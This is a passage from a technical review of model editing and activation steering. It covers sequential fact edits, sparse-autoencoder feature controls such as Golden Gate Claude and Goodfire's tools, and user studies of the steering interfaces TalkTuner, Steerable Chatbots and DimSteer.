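- ‖W₀‖ + b·(1 + log t) when the method also protects the earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit
- ‖W₀‖ + b when the result is the same as a single batch

The constants a and b depend on the model and the edits. After 10,000 edits, the added term in the second limit is about ten times as large as the one in the third.

Liu and colleagues designed a method of the third kind. It keeps a running summary of earlier edits, so that after each new edit the weights are as they would be if all the edits had been made in a single batch. After 10,000 successive CounterFact edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited prompts, and its score on a test of general knowledge was two points lower than after 1,000 edits. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0% of reworded prompts, and its score on facts that should have stayed the same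 was 8.8%. That last score was already 11.3% after 1,000 edits, and without a figure for the unedited model it is hard to tell how far editing lowered it. On a different set of facts, the scores for reworded prompts and unchanged facts were 84.5% and 37.2%.

Other recent methods also avoid collapse for longer. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) kept scores on general knowledge and maths steady over 3,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines methods that remain stable over 20,000 edits and finds that they collapse immediately without a step that normalises each update using statistics from earlier ones. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. In the paper's examples, its output stays readable after 20,000 edits, while competing methods lose early edits or produce broken text. Collapse therefore looks increasingly avoidable, at least in models of around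 eight billion weights.

One person correcting occasional mistakes would not get near 20,000 edits, but a public tool that applied everyone's corrections to one shared model might. A few dozen edits can matter too. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested whether edited models could still use new facts when following instructions. With the paper's own method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

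### If the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome

All these tests depend on someone knowing which answers should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The new fact does not settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Philosophers have debated for decades how a rational person should revise beliefs in such cases and have not agreed on a method.

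The problem is worse because an edit such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" comes without a source or an explanation. The person making the edit might mean that workers moved the tower there last year, or that it has always stood there. The table compares these two interpretations.

| Status | Question | If workers moved it last year | If it has always stood in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must change | Which country is the tower in? | Italy | Italy |
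| Must change | Can visitors climb it during a weekend in Paris? | No | No |
| Must change | Which famous iron tower is in Rome? | The Eiffel Tower | The Eiffel Tower |
| Must not change | Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Paris |
| Must not change | Which city is the Champ de Mars in? | Paris | Paris |
| Must not change | What is the tower made of? | Iron | Iron |
| Undecided | Where was the tower in 1950? | Paris | Rome |
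| Undecided | What was the main attraction of the 1889 world's fair in Paris? | The Eiffel Tower | Unknown |
| Undecided | Which country does the tower symbolise? | France, Italy or both | Probably Italy |

If the editor is writing a novel, there is a third possibility: none of the answers should change outside the story.

Researchers face the same difficulty when they write tests. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) uses this same edit in its instructions for people who rate edited models' texts. One example lists "The Eiffel Tower is located in France" among the old facts and marks a passage that puts the tower in Rome as inconsistent with them, even though the tower cannot be in Rome and still be in France. In another example, a passage that keeps the tower in Paris passes because the fact being checked is the location of the Champ de Mars.

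Many consequences of an edit are also a matter of probability. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate changes how likely it seems to be venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much. Nobody can calculate every such consequence for the real world, so Hase and colleagues invented a simplified world in which they could. In that world, a person's place of education makes some occupations more likely. They trained a small model on sentences about this world and then edited single facts. The model gave the new answer every time, but when an edit should have changed a second answer about the same person, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. The model had just 83 million weights and the researchers used only one editing method, so larger models may do better.

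Even a perfect editing method would therefore need instructions that a non-expert is unlikely to supply. The usual three-field form has no field for when or why the tower moved. Someone would have to settle these open questions, or the software would fill in answers without notifying the user.

The consequences of a true correction are easier to work out, because the user can look most of them up, but they still take some thought. After a change of prime minister, a model should change its answer about who lives at 10 Downing Street but not about who led the government in 2020. Most tests also give little evidence of how well editing methods correct real mistakes. Hase and colleagues point out that nearly all of them replace true answers with false ones, which earlier research found easier than correcting a model's errors.

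## Turning a concept up or down with labelled features

A control for a whole concept is easier to use than a form for editing a fact, because the user doesn't have to split a fact into subject, relation and answer. The user searches for a label such as "Eiffel Tower" and raises a number, and the model starts writing about the tower. But the control's usefulness depends on its label, and many labels describe when a feature becomes active rather than what happens when someone turns it up.

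### From an activation to a labelled feature

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on a model's activations. It converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Training sets the numbers in E, D, b and c, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus the constant c. Training tries to make the following total as small as possible:

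‖h − ĥ‖² + β × (sum of the strengths)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises the use of many features. For example, if a toy activation is (2, 1) and every direction has length 1, the network could rebuild it from a "landmark" feature along (1, 0) with strength 2 and a "France" feature along (0, 1) with strength 1, for a total strength of 3. A single "Eiffel Tower" feature along (2, 1) would need a strength of only about 2.2, so the penalty favours the more specific feature.

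Real feature lists are much longer. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders that turn each activation of Gemma-2-2B, a list of 2,304 numbers, into 16,384 feature strengths. Only a few features are active at once. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining models, has an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B in which about 91 features are active on average.

Training produces numbered features without names, so another language model usually writes the labels. In Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, software collects texts that activated a feature strongly or weakly and asks Claude what they have in common. To test a label, Goodfire gives a model the label and two texts and asks which text activates the feature. In a harder version, used when a label closely resembles others, the model must pick the right text from four.

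These tests measure whether a label predicts when a feature is active, not what changes when someone turns the feature up. Goodfire also found that labelling often fails for the most influential features, because many of them are active on punctuation or on the special markers in a chat. For these features, Claude tends to describe the punctuation mark and miss the information about the conversation that the model stores there.

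### Too little and too much

The rebuilt activation is never a perfect copy, so Goodfire's software keeps the leftover error, h − ĥ, and adds it back after any change. If a user raises one feature's strength by α, everything else cancels out and the new activation is

h′ = h + αd

where d is the feature's direction. A negative α pushes the activation the other way. Some tools instead hold the feature at a fixed strength, which researchers call clamping.

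The earlier toy model shows why α is hard to set. Its scores for "Paris", "Rome" and "the" come from the lists (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose a feature labelled "Rome" has the direction (1, −1), and the software adds it at two places in a text. At the first place, the activation is (2, 1) and the model would normally write "Paris". At the second, it is (−4, 6) and the model would normally write "the".

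| Setting α | Top word at the first place | Top word at the second place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paris | the |
| 0.5 | Paris | the |
| 2 | Rome | the |
| 10 | Rome | Rome |

Below 1, the setting changes the scores but not the top word. Between 1 and 4, it changes the city without changing the grammar. Above 6, "Rome" has the top score at both places, and a model steered this hard would write "Rome Rome Rome". In a real model, the added direction also passes through the remaining layers, so nobody can calculate the useful range this way.

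In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) looked for that range in Llama 3.1 8B, using a layer 15 feature labelled "Eiffel Tower". At a setting of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 it wrote repetitive gibberish. But when the prompt asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. A user who found a good setting with one question could therefore get nonsense or see no effect with the next.

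The best setting was about half the typical size of an activation in that layer. This rule is useful to someone who can measure activations, but it doesn't give users a fixed number. Activations grow from layer to layer and tools scale their controls differently, so a setting of 5 that is mild in one tool may ruin the output in another.

### Public demonstrations

In the best-known demonstration of this technique, in May 2024, Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public chat with the result. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) preserved a recipe that ended with pouring melted chocolate over the bridge, which appeared above a notice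 that users should not expect reasonable answers. Users could choose the altered model by clicking a logo, but could not adjust the feature or pick another.

Goodfire gave users more control. Its first chat interface, released in September 2024, ran Llama 3 8B, listed features that had contributed to a reply, and let users strengthen or block them. The company also limited which features it offered, removing about 30% of them for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, because they were harmful or never active.

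Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* shows how strengthening a feature for pirate speech affected the facts in an answer about the Andromeda galaxy. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate expressions appeared, and by about 0.5 the whole style had changed. At 0.6, most facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1, many were wrong, and some quantities appeared in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the language model that scored the answers still gave a high mark because it was judging coherence and pirate style. A person checking only whether the control worked could easily miss the false claims too.

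Neuronpedia offers far more features. The Eiffel Tower feature in Louapre's experiment is one of 131,072 at its layer, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label on its Neuronpedia page. Visitors can search the labels and steer several open-weight models in the browser.

| Demonstration | What the user controls | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | One feature, at a fixed strength | Online for 24 hours in May 2024 |
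| Goodfire's interface and programming access | Many features and their strengths | Deprecated, according to a notice of February 2026 |
| Neuronpedia | Many features and their strengths | Steering page online in late 2025; the site hosted new demonstrations in 2026 |
| Eiffel Tower Llama | Conversation with a steered model | Hugging Face's *eiffel-tower-llama-demo* running in late 2025 |

Goodfire also released its autoencoders for download, so someone who can run the models could rebuild the controls, but this is little help to a non-expert who relied on the website.

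### Emphasis is not correction

These demonstrations show that changing an activation can cause a concept to dominate a model's writing, even with no instruction in the prompt. This does not establish that anyone can correct a belief the same way.

Correcting a fact requires connecting two things, such as the Eiffel Tower and Paris, but a feature control has only a label and a strength. Suppose a model wrongly places the tower in Rome. Turning up "Eiffel Tower" would make it write more about the tower, perhaps still placing it in Rome. Turning up "Paris" might fix that answer, but the software adds the same direction during every other answer, including one about the Colosseum. Turning down "Rome" could suppress the city in answers where it is correct. Friedman and Song's experiment with Gemma-2-2B also casts doubt on this method, since changing one feature rarely made the model place the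 tower in another city.

The claims that steering produces can be unstable. Louapre mentions cases in which the steered model said it was the Eiffel Tower and then retracted this in the next sentence. A fair test of a correction would include reworded questions, questions about its consequences and questions about neighbouring facts, as researchers' tests of weight edits do. The public demonstrations did not include such a test.

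Adjusting a feature can change a model's answers to questions of opinion. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that turning up a feature labelled "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. That feature represents a stance, so making it stronger has an obvious meaning, but turning up a date or a birthplace does not make it more correct.

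### Features that recognise and features that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains why some accurately labelled features are useless as controls. Input features respond to a concept in the text a model is reading, while output features make the model write about a concept. Labels normally come from texts that activate a feature, so they describe what it responds to rather than how it affects the model's writing.

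One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "primary". With this feature at a medium setting, the model wrote about a teacher, with no clear sign of the concept. At a high setting, it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 for "hair" worked much better. At a suitable setting, the model described a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, but at a high setting it wrote only "hair hair hair".

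Arad and colleagues tell the two kinds apart with an output score. They first use the logit lens on the feature's direction to list the 20 words it should promote. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the feature up strongly, and look at the highest-ranked of those words:

P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here r is the word's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p is the word's probability. The output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without it. When a word ranks near the top, r/V is close to zero, so the score is nearly the word's gain in probability. The "hair" feature scored 0.81, and the "primary" feature scored 0.000005.

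Of 2,600 features from Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2-9B, few had both high input scores and high output scores. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones, while most features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. A threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. If a public tool listed every feature with a convincing label, many of its controls would probably do little.

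The few features that scored high on both sides also had problems. A feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, because the two words often appear together.

The output score may be too strict for some purposes. It is based only on the next word, so it could miss a feature that changes the topic over several sentences. Goodfire found the middle layers best for steering, and Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature came from layer 15 of 32. Arad and colleagues measured much of their improvement by counting the same words that the score uses, which makes some improvement almost inevitable. Their test on AxBench, a separate benchmark, is better evidence.

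### Features compared with a written instruction

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a steered model mentions the chosen concept, follows the user's instruction and writes fluently. A language model rates each quality from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a model steered towards "hair" scores zero overall if it writes only that word.

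The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B at two layers. The written instruction tells the model to include the concept. ReFT-r1 is a steering method that learns a direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Autoencoder features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, repeated by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
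| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from filtering features, measured against the original AxBench result. Their repeat without the filter also scored higher than the original, possibly because they had to draw a new sample of instructions. Compared with that repeat, the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, and users would have no control for those concepts. Even with these advantages, features scored about half as high as a written instruction.

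Louapre reached a similar result with the Eiffel Tower. After choosing the best setting, he compared the steered model with an unsteered one given a system prompt to mention the tower in every answer. Across 400 requests, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the request and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, against 1.67 for the prompted model. The overall score is lower than any of the three averages because many individual answers failed completely on one measure.

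Clamping the feature produced more mentions of the Eiffel Tower without making the text less fluent, and penalising repeated words made it more readable. Combining eight features for the tower from four layers worked only slightly better than using one. The experiment covered one concept in a small model, and Louapre warns that the result is hard to generalise.

Choosing features for the user does not solve the problem either. Goodfire's Auto Steer function accepted a request such as "be funny", generated examples with and without that quality, found the features that distinguished them and set their strengths. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire had promoted steering as "zero data, no-code fine-tuning", which is close to what a non-expert would want.

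*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer with 14 requested styles and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer's coherence and match to the requested style on separate five-point scales.

| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
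| Llama 3.1 8B, written request | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, written request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

The loss of accuracy depended on the style. Steering the smaller model to be concise left its accuracy at about 61%. Steering it to be "educational and accessible" reduced accuracy to 24.7%, roughly the score from guessing on four-option questions. Some of these errors were failures to finish the task, since an answer without the required marker counted as wrong.

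Sprejer and colleagues conclude that a written request gives the best balance. That is probably right for these questions, but the request hardly changed the larger model's style, which partly explains why accuracy stayed high. A fairer comparison would adjust both methods until they changed the style equally. The AxBench and Eiffel Tower results do not have this weakness, because there the written instruction was also better at getting the concept into the text.

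### Effects that the label does not mention

A control can change the wrong thing even when the model stays coherent and accurate. Anthropic introduced Golden Gate Claude as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. Five months later, it published a more cautious evaluation of 29 features in the same model, most of them related to social bias or politics. Accuracy on general knowledge stayed fairly steady at settings between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

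Within the safe range, turning up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's measured gender bias by 10%. A user hoping to make the model fairer would probably have moved the control in the wrong direction. Anthropic suggests that the feature may have made the model overemphasize gender. The same change raised measured age bias by 13%, although the feature was not necessarily active in texts about age.

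The political features had similar side effects. The anti-abortion feature changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. But another feature, "Multiple perspectives and balance", had roughly the effect its label suggests. It lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with little loss of accuracy.

Anthropic tested only 29 of several million features, and the measurements were noisy. In preliminary experiments, written instructions had side effects comparable to those of steering. However, a person can reread an instruction to see how it might be misunderstood, whereas a feature's label gives no clue to its side effects.

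The effect of steering may also depend on the kind of model. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a purpose such as chat. Steering suppressed the stereotyped answers as intended before fine-tuning, but afterwards it mainly suppressed unrelated answers, a difference that was not visible in a single overall bias score.

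### Better ways to choose features

If labels are a poor guide, software can choose features by their effects instead. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that training rewards autoencoders for copying the model's activations accurately from a short list of features, and that usefulness for steering is not a primary goal. *CorrSteer* (2025) looks for features whose strength correlates with correct answers while the model writes, then checks them by steering. It reports a gain of 3.3% on MMLU, so steering does not have to reduce accuracy when the software selects features for accuracy.

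*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) examines methods that steer with at least a hundred features at once. These methods score each feature by how differently it behaves in good and bad examples, then take the highest-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues replaced half of the top 100 with features chosen at random from slightly further down the ranking, and some of the resulting sets worked better than the original.

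They attribute this to feature splitting: an autoencoder often divides one concept among several similar features, and a useful part of the concept can get a low score. Their method therefore also adds, at reduced strength, features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. The largest improvement was in making text less toxic, where one method's success rate with Llama 2 7B rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. Most other gains were around one or two percentage points. The main comparison was with other steering methods, not with written instructions.

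Goodfire had noticed the same splitting in its chat interface. Strengthening a behaviour usually required changing only one feature, but blocking it often required changing several, perhaps because similar features made up for the missing one. Some features had little effect even though they looked similar to others that worked well. Goodfire suspects that the model spreads such concepts over several layers, so an autoencoder at a single layer captures only part of them.

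Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, address that problem by training the features at each layer to predict those at the next, and the features at the last layer to predict the model's output. In eight small models, this made features in neighbouring layers correspond more closely. Kaneko and colleagues caution that closer correspondence does not by itself make features understandable to people.

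Better feature selection could also produce a control that combines a hundred or more features under a label such as "positive tone". Nobody could check that label by reading about one feature, so the user would have to judge the control by what it does.

### Searching for a feature and checking it

ConceptViz guides users through that kind of check in three stages: finding a suitable set of features, interpreting one of them, and testing whether the interpretation holds.

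The user starts by searching for a word such as "plant". GPT-4o suggests a more specific query, and the software ranks feature labels by how close they are in meaning to the query. The software also recommends a layer and displays the features as a map of related topics. After choosing a feature, the user can read texts that activate it and see which words it makes more likely. A separate plot highlights texts that activate the feature strongly but do not fit its label.

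In one demonstration, the plot showed a problem with a feature labelled as referring to plants and related topics. One of the texts that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature was apparently responding to the word as well as the botanical idea.

The user then turned the feature up and down while the model continued a sentence about entering the most beautiful garden in the world. Higher settings produced more plants, and lower ones moved the text towards feelings and surroundings. This is a fairly easy test, since a garden already suggests plants. Arad and colleagues' neutral opening would show more clearly whether the feature can introduce the concept. The search had also led the user to layer 4 of 26, where Arad and colleagues found mostly input features in the same model. Ranking layers by their labels may therefore steer people away from the layers with the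 strongest controls.

In another demonstration, a user tested names to tell two similar features apart. Both features responded to modern fictional heroes. The second also responded to Harry Potter, but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that the first represented heroes in general and the second represented characters from entertainment franchises. To find that difference, the user had to choose counterexamples deliberately, a skill that the philosophy students using the logit lens often lacked.

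Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, the students looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then explored a concept of their own. They rated the system 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning and 4.58 for ease of use. Li and colleagues report these ratings and the students' comments, but not how often the students chose a good feature or interpreted it correctly.

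One participant said that users had to know what different layers represent to use the layer recommendations well. Another thought the system could appeal to language-model enthusiasts outside research. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not capture the difficulties novices would have.

None of these experiments gave lay users labelled autoencoder features and measured what they could do with them. The sliders in DimSteer come from differences between drafts, not from an autoencoder, so tests of such sliders don't show what lay users can do with autoencoder features. Golden Gate Claude was open to the public, but users couldn't search for features by label or set their strength, and Anthropic published no measurements of what users learned from it.

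## Sliders and dashboards tested with users

Researchers have run user studies of three tools that change a model's activations without an autoencoder. TalkTuner lets people correct what a chatbot assumes about them. Steerable Chatbots lets them set a preference, such as budget or luxury, and DimSteer gives them sliders for the style of a draft. People using these tools wanted a better answer or text, so the studies can show whether the controls helped. PatchLens users, by contrast, moved activations around to learn how a model works.

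### TalkTuner: correcting a chatbot's picture of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced TalkTuner, which runs on the older open model Llama-2-Chat-13B, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. A panel beside the chat window shows the user's apparent age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. All four start as "unknown" and change during the conversation. Clicking an arrow pins an attribute at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

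The percentages come from probes. Real conversations labelled with these attributes are hard to get, so the researchers trained and tested the probes on 13,900 conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat simulated users of each kind. To infer a user's gender, for example, the software adds "I think the gender of this user is" after the latest message and applies the probe to the activation at the last token. On conversations kept out of training, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

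A probe's list of numbers, w, can also serve as a steering direction. In the earlier toy example, w was (1, −1), the activation was (2, 1), and the gauge showed 73%. Adding w twice changes the activation to (4, −1) and moves the gauge to 99%. The gauge would rise even if w had nothing to do with how the model answers, because the software has added exactly what the probe measures. Testing whether the control works therefore requires checking the chatbot's answers.

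Chen and colleagues therefore wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 tried to match each answer to its setting. It succeeded on 80% to 93% of the questions when the researchers steered with the probes described above. They also trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies. These were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes but better at steering the answers, with success rates of 93% to 100%.

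Accurate probes also don't prove that the researchers had found the model's own representation of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without using a language model. It identified the user's age group 98% of the time, gender 92%, education 97% and socioeconomic status 96%, close to the 98%, 94%, 96% and 97% scored by the probes that read the model's activations. The models playing the users had been told to make the attribute show, so a classifier could detect it from the text alone.

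Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. GPT-4's comparison of answers separately shows that the directions affect what the chatbot writes, but a direction that represented stereotypically feminine topics rather than the user's gender could also pass that test.

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner. Sixteen were students or researchers, nine had doctorates, and most had a background in science or technology, so they were not representative of the general public. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a plain chat window for one task, the dashboard without its controls for another, and the full dashboard for the third.

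After six turns of conversation, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The sample was eight men and eleven women, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

Even when the panel was wrong about a user, it could be informative because it showed what the chatbot assumed. In one case, the chatbot treated a man as a woman and suggested dresses, and the panel showed the wrong gender.

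Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. Three noticed more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers that way, said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". Participants compared only a few answers, so their findings suggest what to test but don't show how often the chatbot is biased.

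Participants strongly wanted to see the panel (6.11 out of 7) and to use its controls (6.00), although five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether those guesses were right. Participants often, and reasonably, trusted it less after finding stereotypes.

### Steerable Chatbots: setting a preference

TalkTuner's arrows go to one extreme or the other, but many preferences are a matter of degree. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, gave users a slider from −100 for budget to 100 for luxury. They had GPT-4o write answers suited to people at each end, trained probes to tell the two kinds apart, and used the probes' weights as the steering direction. They made other sliders the same way, including one from touristy to hipster and another from Asian to American food.

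The researchers first tried the method on five open models with up to nine billion weights. Setting the strength too high spoiled the writing, as it had with Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature, and the usable range differed between models. For the user study, they chose Gemma-2-9B and limited the slider to that model's usable range.

To score an answer for cost, the software compared it with hundreds of Yelp reviews:

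effect = similarity to reviews of expensive places − similarity to reviews of cheap places

Fourteen people used the slider and three other versions of the chatbot. One version set the steering strength before the conversation by asking the user to compare pairs of answers. Another adjusted it during the conversation when the user seemed dissatisfied. The last had no steering, so users could only express their preferences by typing them. The tasks were choosing gifts, planning a holiday, finding a restaurant and picking recipes. Before the tasks, participants rated their preferences from 1 to 10.

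The table gives correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly.

| Version | Steering strength and answers | Stated preference and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Comparing pairs beforehand | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learning from the conversation | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Typing only | No steering | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.46 means that people's stated preferences account for about a fifth of the variation in the answers. That is modest, but the correlation for typing alone was not reliably different from zero. The figures include several answers from each person, so the evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests. Bo and colleagues also describe typing without guidance as a relatively weak baseline.

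This result seems to contradict the AxBench and Eiffel Tower experiments, in which written instructions beat steering, but in those experiments researchers wrote the instructions and stated exactly what they wanted. Participants in this study wrote their own messages, which averaged only 59 characters in the typing-only version. A slider may help mainly because it prompts people to express a preference they would otherwise leave out, not because steering works better than written instructions.

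The version that compared pairs of answers went wrong for one participant. It shows two answers written at different strengths. If the user slightly prefers one, the software moves the other answer's strength halfway towards it, and after two or three rounds it averages the two strengths. Suppose the first pair uses −100 and 100, and the user slightly prefers the budget answer, which is at −100. The software moves 100 to 0. If the user makes the same choice again, it moves 0 to −50, and the average of −100 and −50 is −75.

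The participant wanted luxury gifts, but their calibration ended at −75, close to the budget end. People can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to price, such as a more original gift idea, and the software would still count the choice as a preference for cheaper gifts. The participant then had to correct the chatbot by typing requests for "reputable or designer options".

Such corrections probably explain why the answers in the calibrated version matched people's preferences better than in any other version (0.59 in the table), even though the calibrated strengths had almost no relationship with the answers. Much of that match must have come from what people typed, so it is poor evidence that the calibration worked. When the researchers compared the steering strengths directly with people's stated preferences, the slider came closest.

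Average ratings of control, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly between the steered versions and typing alone. But the 14 participants preferred different versions. Six were most willing to reuse the slider, five the version that learned from the conversation, and three the one that compared pairs. Nobody gave typing alone the top rating. If everyone had picked a favourite at random, this would have happened only about 2% of the time, so people probably did value some form of steering.

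Users who liked the slider valued being able to set one quality and discuss the rest. One critic pointed out that a user and a chatbot may understand the word on a slider differently, and a number from −100 to 100 doesn't resolve the difference. Other users preferred to let the chatbot adjust itself. Some of those who disliked automatic adjustment felt judged by what the chatbot inferred.

### DimSteer: finding sliders in the model's own drafts

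In both of these systems, researchers decided beforehand what users could adjust. DimSteer looks for suitable sliders each time someone enters a writing request:

1. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, writes 30 different drafts in response to the same request.
2. For each draft, the software averages the activations at layer 21 over all the generated tokens, which gives one list of numbers per draft.
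3. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which these lists differ most. The software keeps up to three.
4. Another language model reads drafts from opposite ends of each direction and names the difference in one or two words.

For example, suppose four drafts have averaged activations of (1, 6), (3, 4), (7, 4) and (9, 6). Their overall average is (5, 5). The first numbers differ from it by 4, 2, 2 and 4, and the second numbers by 1 each. Squaring and adding these differences gives 40 for the first number and 4 for the second. The direction (1, 0) therefore accounts for 40/44, or 91%, of the variation and becomes the first slider.

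If the draft at (1, 6) is cool and the one at (9, 6) is friendly, the second model may label this slider "Warmth". But if the friendly draft is also longer, moving the slider will probably lengthen the text too, because the analysis can't separate features that vary together in the drafts.

In an earlier test of this method, Mallavarapu and Gu collected 245 requests for style changes from eight people. About 73% of the directions the software found matched something people had asked for, but they covered only about 44% of what people wanted. DimSteer therefore also lets users type the name of a missing quality. The software has the model write contrasting texts and builds a new slider from the difference in their activations.

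Sixteen people tested DimSteer against a chat window that used the same model. All had written prompts for AI tools before, and 13 used such tools for writing every day. They revised five drafts in each interface, including a description of a thunderstorm, an urgent message about a software crash and a text of their own choosing. The researchers asked them to rely on the sliders in DimSteer and not type instructions, although the tool allows both.

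| Measure | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Median workload, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Median perceived success, from 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Median number of revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| People who said it took less effort | 2 | 14 |
| People who felt more in control with it | 7 | 9 |
| People who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

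Every participant reported a lower workload with the sliders. They also finished sooner while making slightly more revisions, so each revision took less time and thought. These gains came even though a new draft took about 15 seconds to appear after a slider moved, much slower than the immediate feedback Shneiderman asked for. The writers' ratings of their own success did not differ reliably. No independent readers compared the finished texts, so it is unknown whether the sliders made them better or worse.

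Participants seemed to benefit from seeing options they had not considered. All 16 said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One person wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable but could not describe how, then recognised the idea in a slider called "Dissonance".

A list of suggestions from an ordinary chatbot might provide much of the same benefit. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared DimSteer's slider names with names suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chat model. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons, but rated the individual names useful about equally often (81% for DimSteer and 84% for the chat model). They could not move either set of sliders, so the follow-up tested only the names.

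Users generally agreed that the labels described the changes accurately, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. They were less sure about side effects. The statement "The sliders changed only what their labels described" had a median rating of 4.5, which was not reliably above the neutral rating of 4.

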